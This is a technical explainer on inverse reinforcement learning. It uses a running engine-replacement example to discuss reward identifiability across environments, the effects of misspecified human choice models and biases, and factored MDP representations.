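The engine passes the test, because keeping and replacing a new engine lead to the same average h only if h(new) = h(worn). But in this case the data show that the assumption of a state-only reward is wrong. Under such a reward, the log odds would depend only on the future and would be exactly twice as large for a worn engine as for a new one. They are 0.10 for the worn engine and 1.55 for the new one.

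Features restrict the reward in a similar way. The remaining ambiguity is any shaping that the features can express, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rank condition for demonstrators in two environments. The engine's two features rule out all shaping in a single environment. They make replacement cost the same in both states, which forces h(new) = h(worn), and they fix the reward for keeping a new engine at zero, which forces that common value to be zero too. This is why the likelihood methods recovered −1 and −2. Without those two assumptions, the shaped reward would have fitted the same frequencies just as well. Additive rewards, which factored models use, shrink the set of possible rewards in the same way.

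### Watching the demonstrator in a second environment

With longer-lasting engines, the owner would behave differently under the true reward than under the shaped one. An observer who watched the owner before and after the improvement would see 42% instead of 33%, and could discard the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work. Let the two environments have transition models p₁ and p₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The data leave open any change in the reward that is a shaping in both environments at once, so that

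γ₁E₁[h₁(s')|s,a] − h₁(s) = γ₂E₂[h₂(s')|s,a] − h₂(s) for every s and a

If this holds only when h₁ or h₂ is constant, the two sets of choice probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition as requiring that no two potentials turn one reward into the same shaped reward in both environments.

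Rolland and colleagues made the condition easy to check. Their test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action a, where T_a is the action's transition matrix, and stacks the results for all actions. The condition holds exactly when the stack has rank 2|S| − 1. For the engine with wear probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the required rank is 3. Because replacement always leads to a new engine, its two equations give h₁ = h₂. The equation for keeping a new engine then becomes 0.45h(new) + 0.45h(worn) = 0.81h(new) + 0.09h(worn), which is true only if h is constant, so the stack has rank 3 and the condition holds.

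A difference in patience can help identify the reward, just as a difference in transitions can. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward and a transition model but have different discount factors. Subtracting the condition for one action from the condition for another shows that γ₁h₁ − γ₂h₂ must have the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁h₁ − γ₂h₂ is constant, and so is h₁ − h₂. Because the discount factors differ, h₁ and h₂ must then each be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that requiring only constant functions to have this property is the same rank condition as for state-only rewards, although here the reward can depend on the action.

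A known deadline also helps identify the reward. Suppose the owner leases the engine, returns it at the end and gets nothing for its condition. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the log odds of keeping the engine equal the difference in immediate reward between keeping and replacing it. This difference is 2 for a new engine and 1 for a worn one, so the owner keeps 88% of new engines and 73% of worn ones. One period earlier, the owner also cares about which engine they will have in the last period, so their choices reveal the difference between the rewards for replacing a new engine and a worn one. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final payoff, every state is reachable by the end, and different action sequences produce as many independent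 patterns of discounted state visits as there are states.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could find two environments with the same reward by following one demonstrator through a change in environment, which is common in economics and finance. This assumes that the reward stayed the same and that the demonstrator noticed the change and adapted.

### Exogenous variables and partial identification

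Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are observed. Suppose the engine's state also includes the weather, which evolves independently of what the owner does. The owner may dislike rain a great deal or not at all, but this preference doesn't affect any decision about engines. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such an exogenous variable, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant, even if the variable evolves differently in each environment.

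This matters less for prediction, because a dislike of rain wouldn't affect decisions in a new environment either if the owner still couldn't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits demonstrators in environments 1 and 2 also gives the optimal policy in environment 3. The answer is another exact rank condition, which holds if and only if watching a third demonstrator in environment 3 would add no information about the reward.

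They tested this on a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of that choice. The model had 400 states, and the two demonstrators faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. Yet the condition for prediction held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two. Writing the reward in terms of three features (output, existing capital and investment) raised the rank of the enlarged matrix to 803, the maximum, and determined the reward exactly.

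Predicting behaviour can require more than two demonstrators. In a 400-state grid where a random wind pushed the agent, the reward was never fully identifiable, but four demonstrators with different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

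### Why rank conditions fail with finite data

A tiny difference between environments is enough to satisfy the rank condition, but telling the rewards apart may then take many more observations. In the engine example, the condition holds for wear probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and also for 0.5 and 0.45. With 0.45, the owner would keep 51.6% of worn engines in the new environment under the true reward and 50.6% under the shaped reward. The observer would need about 11,000 decisions about worn engines to separate these by two standard errors. With 0.1, about 120 would be enough.

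*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but the inferred reward can be the exact opposite of the true one. There are two states, and two demonstrators who prefer state 1. In one demonstrator's environment, actions have no effect, and in the other's, only one action in one state has a slight effect. Because the demonstrators could hardly influence where they ended up, their behaviour is also nearly optimal under the opposite reward, which favours state 0. If an agent plans with this opposite reward in a third environment, where it can choose whether to stay in state 1, it has a 64% chance of leaving state 1 when σ = 1, compared with 34% under the true reward.

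They replace the rank with an angle. All the shapings in one environment form a subspace, and two such subspaces always share the constants, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second, θ₂, measures how different the remaining shapings are. If a reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within ε̂, then in any environment its policy loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ_R sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ_R are constants that depend on the regulariser and the MDP. The rank condition says only that θ₂ isn't zero. For the engine, θ₂ is 15.3° between wear probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and 1.6° between 0.5 and 0.45. The bound is therefore about 90 times as large for the more similar pair, close to the ratio of 11,000 to 120.

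Earlier authors had noticed part of this problem. Cao and colleagues warned that their linear system must be well conditioned, and Rolland and colleagues showed by what margin the rank test must pass when the transition probabilities are estimated. The angle adds a bound on the loss in a new environment.

With only one demonstrator, the bound has a second part that more data can't reduce. It grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the old environment and the new one, so a reward inferred in one environment transfers safely only to similar ones.

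The bounds contain constants that can be too large for them to give useful numerical estimates. For softmax demonstrators, the two-environment bound contains a factor exp(2R/((1−γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the noise scale. With R = 2, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, as in the engine example, this factor is exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The bounds are more useful for comparing environments. In their grid experiments, two demonstrators faced winds from different directions and each provided between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a grid with wind from a new direction and to a grid with no wind and rearranged actions.

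### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Even when an anchor determines the reward, errors in estimating it carry over to the new environment. Hao and colleagues study an observer who has expert demonstrations from a source environment and transitions, not necessarily an expert's, from a target environment. The obvious, modular approach is to solve the source equations for the reward and then use that reward to solve the soft Bellman equation in the target. If the source solution doesn't satisfy its equation exactly, the remaining error enters the target reward directly.

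The coupled method solves the source and target equations together as one minimax problem. One set of functions contains the candidate solutions, and another is used to find where those candidates violate the equations. Solving them together adds a correction to the target equation that cancels the first-order effect of the remaining source error. The correction can't cancel the error from estimating the source transitions, which affects both methods equally.

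The tests used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, with no treatment as the anchor. The target data were 25,000 episodes of 20 steps each, and the smallest source data set had 2,500 episodes. The table shows the results for that source size, averaged over 10 data sets with 10 runs each. At a lower target temperature, treatment choices are less random.

| Target temperature | Error in V, modular | Error in V, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
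|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the value function by a factor of 8 to 12. Regret, which measures how much worse the resulting treatment policy is than the best one, fell by only 1% to 4%. The gain therefore matters mostly for evaluating a policy and much less for finding one. A variant of the method had a similar error in the value function but more than three times the error in the reward, because it estimated the value of the anchor action poorly and every other reward depends on that value. All of these results assume that the anchor action's reward is correct.

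### Choosing where to watch

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, an observer who can choose should pick those. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that picks an environment from a fixed list each round and sees the expert act in it. This suits a robotics lab, where it is easy to change an object's friction but an expert's time is expensive.

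The method measures information by the curvature (Hessian) of the optimal value as a function of the reward weights. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the reward in that direction would visibly change the softmax policy, and it is zero in directions that correspond to reward shaping. The algorithm first cycles through every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where the learner has the least.

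After this warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many reward directions the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. An environment outside the list has an additional error from reward directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this error.

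Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner had 10 environments and 100 demonstrations, and they then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss in those new environments, multiplied by 100. In the uniform sets, any two environments differed by about the same amount, while the arbitrary sets included some near-duplicates and some environments unlike the rest.

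| Method | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when they were unevenly spread, but cycling through them was nearly as good when they were equally different. In the last two rows, the reward inferred from demonstrations in only one environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's behaviour, which complicates Ng and Russell's case for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. Planning with an arbitrary reward from the equivalent set can give worse results than using no reward at all.

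In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally rewarding.

The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the guarantees cover only the version with one. Villin and colleagues regard the warm-up as conservative. The experts in their tests were simulated softmax agents with a noise scale that the learner knew. They prove that if the expert departs from this model, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. For people, that error could be large, and an observer who sees only their choices can't easily tell suboptimal behaviour from an unusual reward.

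## Models of how people choose, and the cost of getting them wrong

Every method so far relies on a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Ng and Russell's observer assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action, and likelihood methods assume softmax choice. The inferred reward depends heavily on this rule. For example, two explanations fit the record of the softmax engine owner exactly. The running cost is 1 and the replacement cost is 2 if the owner plans ahead, but they are 1.45 and 1.55 if the owner thinks only about the current period.

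None of the usual rules describes people well. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human demonstrations differ observably from those the standard models generate. They doubt that anyone will ever write down an error-free model of human choice, except perhaps in narrow domains. An observer could try to learn both the rule and the reward from the data, or accept a wrong rule and ask how much damage it does.

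### Telling a planner from a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal the rule by which a person chooses. They call this rule a planner, a function p that takes a reward R, returns a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly and ask which pairs (p, R) satisfy p(R) = π.

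For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps the reward to π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. The table shows five planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour of an owner who keeps new engines and replaces worn ones.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | The true costs | Keep new engines, replace worn ones |
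| Always returns the observed policy | Zero | Anything |
| Picks the best immediate reward | 1 for what the owner does, 0 otherwise | Repeat what the owner does |
| Picks the worst immediate reward | −1 for what the owner does, 0 otherwise | Replace new engines |
| Picks the worst policy | The true costs with their signs reversed | Replace the engine every period |

The last pair is the most worrying. An assistant that acted on the reversed reward would spend 20, the most any policy can, where the owner spends 6.21. Watching the owner in a second environment helped with potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because someone who always does the worst thing for the reversed reward behaves in every environment exactly like someone who always does the best thing for the true one.

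Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short piece of code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
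2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce the second, third and fourth pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the fifth pair is about as complex as the first.

The true explanation is not necessarily the shortest, even though a short reward and a general planner can generate an enormous amount of behaviour. The shortest program for the policy might itself run the true planner on the true reward. The second pair in the table can then use that whole program as its planner and add a reward of zero. The length of the code doesn't depend on which part of it represents what the person wants.

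Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable planner would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about what counts as rational. The formal results depend on the programming language, because in a suitably contrived language the true pair could have the shortest code. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does require a language in which reversing signs is easy.

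They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. In the engine example, knowing only that the owner dislikes paying for engines rules out the reversed reward, which is the worst case. But even if the observer also knows that replacement costs 2, the softmax owner's record fits two descriptions equally well. The owner could be patient, with a running cost of 1 and a noise scale of 1, or could ignore the future, with a running cost of 1.87 and a noise scale of 1.29.

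The observer could also ask the owner, but an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and using it requires an assumption about how answers relate to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Still, people routinely judge what others want and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions about the planner, and every working IRL method makes some. It does not establish how accurate those assumptions have to be.

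### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate worked out, for each of the standard models, which demonstrators the model can misdescribe while the observer still infers an acceptable reward. They define "acceptable" in two ways. The weaker definition requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

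| Model the observer assumes | Best policies still correct if | Full ranking still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Noisy choice based on the ordinary Q | Every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | Only the noise scale is wrong |
| Softmax choice based on the soft Q | No simple description | Only the noise scale is wrong |

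The second row uses Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, which can meet the weaker standard even when it describes people's choices badly. Suppose an owner takes the best action 90% of the time in each state, however much is at stake. An observer using this likelihood would infer a running cost of 3.41 and a replacement cost of 3.19. Under these costs, the best policy is still to keep new engines and replace worn ones. But the observer would expect replacing worn engines to remain worthwhile until the price of replacement had risen 2.8-fold, when in fact it stops being worthwhile after a rise of about a third.

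The softmax owner breaks the condition in the second row by keeping worn engines 52.5% of the time, although replacing them is optimal. From this owner's behaviour, the same observer would infer a running cost of 0.80 and a replacement cost of 2.20 (see the section on likelihood methods). The running cost is then less than 38% of the replacement cost, so the best policy under the inferred reward never replaces an engine. The two models of noisy choice therefore lead to opposite advice about worn engines.

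### When a small error does large damage

These results assume that the observer has the right discount factor and transition model. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either removes the guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even nearly correct values don't guarantee nearly correct rankings, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected two years earlier. It measures the error in the inferred reward with a distance that ignores potential shaping and differences of scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when their rankings are reversed. If the discount factor or the transition model is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can be guaranteed.

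Because of potential shaping, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the true one is 0.9. The rewards that fit the observed behavior under 0.89 include ones shaped by potentials of any size, such as 0 for a new engine and −100 for a worn one. The shaping cancels at 0.89, but at 0.9 it leaves an extra reward of 1 whenever the engine will be worn next period. A planner that used this reward with the true discount factor would never replace an engine.

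An observer who described the reward with the engine's two features would hardly be affected, because those features allow no shaping. The observer would infer costs of 1.005 and 1.995. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward might avoid their negative results, but the demonstrator's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction.

They also consider small changes in the observed policy, which could come from an unmodelled bias or from limited data. They prove that, when rewards are unrestricted, no continuous choice model, including softmax, can guarantee an accurate reward after such a change. For example, suppose the engine owner's costs were a hundredth of their true size while the noise stayed the same. This owner would keep 50.4% of new engines and 50.1% of worn ones. With the signs of the costs reversed, the figures would be 49.6% and 49.9%, so changing the policy by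 less than one percentage point can reverse the inferred reward.

The original owner has stronger preferences, so small errors matter much less. If the observed frequency for worn engines were 54.5% instead of 52.5%, the inferred running cost would be 0.94 instead of 1. The theorem concerns a single guarantee that must cover every possible reward, so the case of people who barely care about the outcome determines the result.

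Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A person's true behaviour could differ from the assumed model only in a tiny interval around each recorded angle. The difference would be negligible when averaged over all angles, but all the data would fall where the model is wrong. They show that for any data set, some demonstrator of this kind makes the squared error in the reward weights exceed half of its largest possible value. They consider the case contrived, since real biases don't cluster around the actions that happen to be recorded.

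Their optimistic result bounds the expected squared error in the reward weights:

E‖w̃ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(true policy, assumed policy)]

Here w̃ denotes the inferred weights, w denotes the true weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of human choice therefore lowers the limit on the error. For the softmax owner and Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, the average divergence is about 0.007 and the squared error is 0.08, about eleven times as large.

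The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the weights change, and the proof assumes that c is positive for every action in every state. Hong and colleagues explain this roughly as requiring that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them prefer vanilla again. They give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque. It is also demanding because it must hold in each state separately. If the engine owner ignored the future, the choice about a worn engine would depend only on the difference between the two costs, so adding the same amount to both would not change the choice, and c would be zero. The two states together determine both costs, so a condition on the average over states would be easier to meet.

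In experiments on gridworlds and a lunar landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward, both for simulated biases and for one derived from real people's demonstrations. Their results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's worst cases because they assume that the data determine a single best reward, which sets aside the ambiguity behind those cases. Errors in the reward may therefore stay proportional to mistakes in the choice model when the observer uses a few well-chosen features, but there is no such protection when any reward is allowed.

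### What a known bias can reveal

A bias does less harm to reward inference if the observer knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of each bias with inference that always assumed softmax choice. In random MDPs and a driving simulation, the loss from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

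One gridworld has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom one and heads for it. An observer who assumes softmax choice over the whole grid concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the person never considered the top one.

With the right model, irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's rewards than optimal behaviour. The same policy can be optimal for a wide range of rewards, while a biased person's behaviour may vary within that range. In the engine example, suppose the replacement cost is known to be 2 and the true running cost is 1. An optimal owner replaces worn engines, which shows only that the running cost is at least 0.76. A second owner has the same costs but plans as if the discount factor were 0.5, and so keeps worn engines. An observer who knows about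 this impatience can infer that the running cost is at most 1.2. Observing both owners therefore narrows the running cost to between 0.76 and 1.2. An observer who mistook the impatient owner for a patient one would conclude that the running cost is at most 0.76, which rules out the true value.

### Procrastination and missing information

The most direct fix is to include a particular bias in the model and estimate its strength along with the reward. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to do this for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting.

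A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 2, two chocolates in 31 days are worth 2/63 and one chocolate in 30 days is worth 1/61, so the person prefers to wait for two. Thirty days later, one chocolate now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/3, so the person prefers one now. This reversal can't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because each extra day reduces value by the same proportion.

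Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, show how this affects inference. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her total reward by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, less a small penalty that grows with each day of delay. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, but in their simulation she puts it off until the last day.

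They compared a model that assumed Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise with one that also allowed hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first model gave a very high probability that R was less than the cost of working, meaning that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it on the last day, this model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to about where it had started. The second model, which allowed for discounting without assuming it, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

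False beliefs and missing information cause similar mistakes in inferring preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant would infer that this person likes walking. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may think it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. The economists' account of softmax choice doesn't cover the café example, because the observer knows more than the demonstrator. Treating the visit as noise around an informed choice therefore gives the wrong preference.

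Observers can also misjudge what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it isn't clear that the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. People who build software to label actions in video have to decide whether such reflexes count as actions before anyone can use the labels to infer rewards.

Long-term plans are harder still to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict them all, but a small error elsewhere might bring it below 99%, and an observer who judged models by their predictions would then choose the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a detailed enough record would favour the true explanation, since people who pursue a goal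 work differently from people who enjoy the task. They are not reassured, however, because language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on the grammatical structure that linguists expected to matter.

The available records often make the problem worse, because they tend to cover many people for a short time each. If a pooled service record shows that owners keep 52.5% of worn engines, every owner might be undecided, or about half might always keep them while the rest always replace them. We could distinguish these cases only with a record that follows each owner over time.

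### Learning the planner

Modelling biases one by one requires the researcher to know what they are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn them instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). In an interview with Filan, Shah described using a neural network as the planner. The network takes a gridworld and a reward as input and returns a policy, and its layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The method adjusts the network and the rewards together until they reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

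Without further assumptions this failed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies it should. The planner and the rewards together matched the behaviour, but an agent that maximised the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, no better than one that maximised random rewards.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the same planner operates in every environment, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the true reward in half of the environments. The method trains the planner on those, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the other half. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The method trains the planner to reproduce optimal policies in simulated environments, then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrator's behavior. Shah said that this worked reasonably well.

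Filan objected that the strength of the second assumption then depends on incidental settings, such as the number and size of the training steps. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control. To make the first assumption more realistic, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who follows expected utility theory. The observer would then know the reward for some choices. The 2019 study used simulated demonstrators, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn the biases of real people.

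By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to plain softmax choice. He said a useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and softmax does both. It still goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake, because the observer concludes that they wanted the result.

Fitting a separate noise scale to each person doesn't remove this problem. Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy method with a separate noise scale for each demonstrator can keep a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. They instead replace the choice model with a declared limit on each demonstrator's losses.

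### Attitudes to risk

All the planners so far evaluate plans only by their average total reward. People often also care about how much the total varies. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models a demonstrator who maximises E[U(total reward)], where U is an increasing utility function. A straight-line U gives the usual risk-neutral demonstrator, and a U that flattens out as the total grows gives one who avoids risk.

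With such a utility, the best action can depend on how much reward the demonstrator has already collected. Suppose someone can take 50 euros for certain or a 50% chance of 150, and U is the square root. If they have collected nothing so far, the certain payment has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. If they have already collected 1,000 euros, the gamble has a slightly higher expected utility, 32.77 against 32.40. The person therefore chooses differently in the same state. The standard IRL models assume that behaviour depends only on the current state, so an observer using one would have to treat the difference as noise.

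Planning for this demonstrator requires adding the total reward so far to the state, after which the ordinary Bellman equation applies. If all transitions are deterministic, the utility U does not affect which plan is best, because the largest total is best under any increasing U.

Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and infer the utility. As with rewards, many utilities usually fit the demonstrations. Some of them predict the wrong behaviour if the transition model or the reward changes. Demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms with guarantees for finite data and describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They leave for later work the problem of inferring the reward and the utility together, which they call the most interesting and challenging version.

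### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

Knowing the reward also makes it possible to infer what someone believes. Suppose the engine owner thinks that a new engine wears out with probability q, and the observer knows the true rewards but not q. The owner keeps 86.6% of new engines and 42.1% of worn ones, which gives log odds of 1.87 and −0.32. As before, d is the advantage of having a new engine, and

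−0.32 = 1 − 0.9d, which gives d = 1.47

1.87 = 2 − 0.9qd, which gives q = 0.10

The owner believes that new engines wear out 10% of the time. If the true figure is 50%, the observer has found a false belief and can measure the error. The calculation depends on knowing that the owner gets no reward from keeping a new engine. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell this optimism from a liking for new engines, a problem that model-free estimators also have.

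Sport offers real cases in which the reward is hardly in doubt. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues studied one such case, tennis serves, since an observer can safely assume that a player choosing where to serve wants to win.

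## How factored models represent large decision problems

So far the engine owner's problem has had only two states, and the whole reward fit in a table of four numbers. Now suppose the owner runs 20 buses, each with the same kind of engine as before, and employs one mechanic who can replace at most one engine per period. A state now records which engines are new and which are worn, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. There are 21 actions, because the mechanic can replace any one of the 20 engines or none. A full reward table would have about 22 million entries, and a full transition table about 23 trillion.

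Nearly all of these entries are redundant. The cost of running engine 7 is the same whether engine 12 is new or worn, but the full table repeats it for every combination of the other 19 engines' conditions.

### State variables, scopes and additive rewards

A factored MDP avoids this repetition. Boutilier and colleagues proposed the idea in 1995, and *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard definitions. A state is a list of values for a set of variables x_1, …, x_n. In the fleet, x_i is the condition of engine i.

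A dynamic Bayesian network describes the transitions. It is a diagram with every variable drawn twice, once for this period and once for the next, and with arrows to each next-period variable from the present variables that directly affect it, called its parents. Each action has its own network, and the probability of a whole next state is a product with one factor per variable:

p(x'|x,a) = Π_i p(x'_i | parents of x'_i, a)

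In the fleet, engine i's only parent is its own present condition, so four probabilities describe each engine. The probability that it will be worn next period is 0.5 if the mechanic leaves it alone when new, 1 if the mechanic leaves it alone when worn, and 0 if the mechanic replaces it in either condition. This reduces the 23 trillion probabilities to 80.

The scope of a function is the set of variables on which it depends. An additive reward is a sum of local rewards, each with a small scope. For the fleet,

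r(x,a) = Σ_i r_i(x_i,a_i)

where a_i records whether the mechanic keeps or replaces engine i. Each local reward has the four values from the original example (0, −2, −1 and −2), so the whole reward also takes 80 numbers. It is a linear reward of the kind that Abbeel and Ng used, with one feature for each engine, condition and treatment.

### Why the value function loses this structure

Koller and Parr (2013) warn in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that the value function usually can't also be written as a sum of 20 small pieces. Even when transitions and rewards are both factored, the value function eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly.

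We can see this in the fleet by working backwards from a final period. With one period left, replacing a worn engine costs 2 and running it costs 1, so the mechanic does nothing, and the value is −1 for each worn engine. With two periods left, replacing is still not worthwhile. The value is −0.45 for each new engine and −1.90 for each worn one, so the fleet's value is still a sum over engines.

With three periods left, replacing a worn engine gains 0.305, but the mechanic can replace only one. The value is therefore the sum of −1.06 for each new engine and −2.71 for each worn one, plus 0.305 if at least one engine is worn. That last term depends on all 20 engines, and no sum of single-engine functions can reproduce it.

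The mechanic also links the engines' transitions. If the mechanic always replaces the lowest-numbered worn engine, whether engine 20 is replaced depends on the condition of all the others, so engine 20's next condition has 20 parents instead of one. Koller and Parr point out that a transition model can lose its factored form in this way once the action depends on the state, even if each action's network is simple.

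Physical links also spread dependence, but more gradually. In Guestrin and colleagues' main example, an administrator maintains a network of computers and can reboot one per period. A failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. If 20 machines form a ring and each affects only the next, a machine's condition one period ahead depends on the current condition of two machines. Its condition two periods ahead depends on three, and 19 periods ahead on all 20.

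### Planning with local functions

Koller and Parr's response is to approximate. The value function may be close to a sum of local functions even when it isn't exactly one, so they look for the best approximation of the form

V(x) ≈ w_0 + Σ_j w_j h_j(x)

where each basis function h_j has a small scope. For the fleet, let h_i be 1 if engine i is worn and 0 if it is new. The planner then has to find 21 weights instead of a million values.

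A linear program can find the weights. The exact value function is the smallest V that satisfies V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state and action. The approximate linear program replaces V with the weighted sum and minimises the sum's average over states. Guestrin and colleagues do this in three steps.

**1. Look one period ahead.** The expected next value of h_i depends only on the parents of engine i, so the planner can compute it without listing states. With γ = 0.9, moving everything to one side turns the constraint for action a into

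0 ≥ −0.1w_0 + Σ_i c_i(x_i,a_i) for every x

where each engine contributes one of four terms.

| Engine i | Action | c_i |
|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0.45w_i |
| New | Replace | −2 |
| Worn | Keep | −1 − 0.1w_i |
| Worn | Replace | −2 − w_i |

For each action, the planner can replace the constraints for individual states with one constraint that uses the maximum of the right-hand side over x. If the inequality holds in the state where the right-hand side is largest, it holds in every state.

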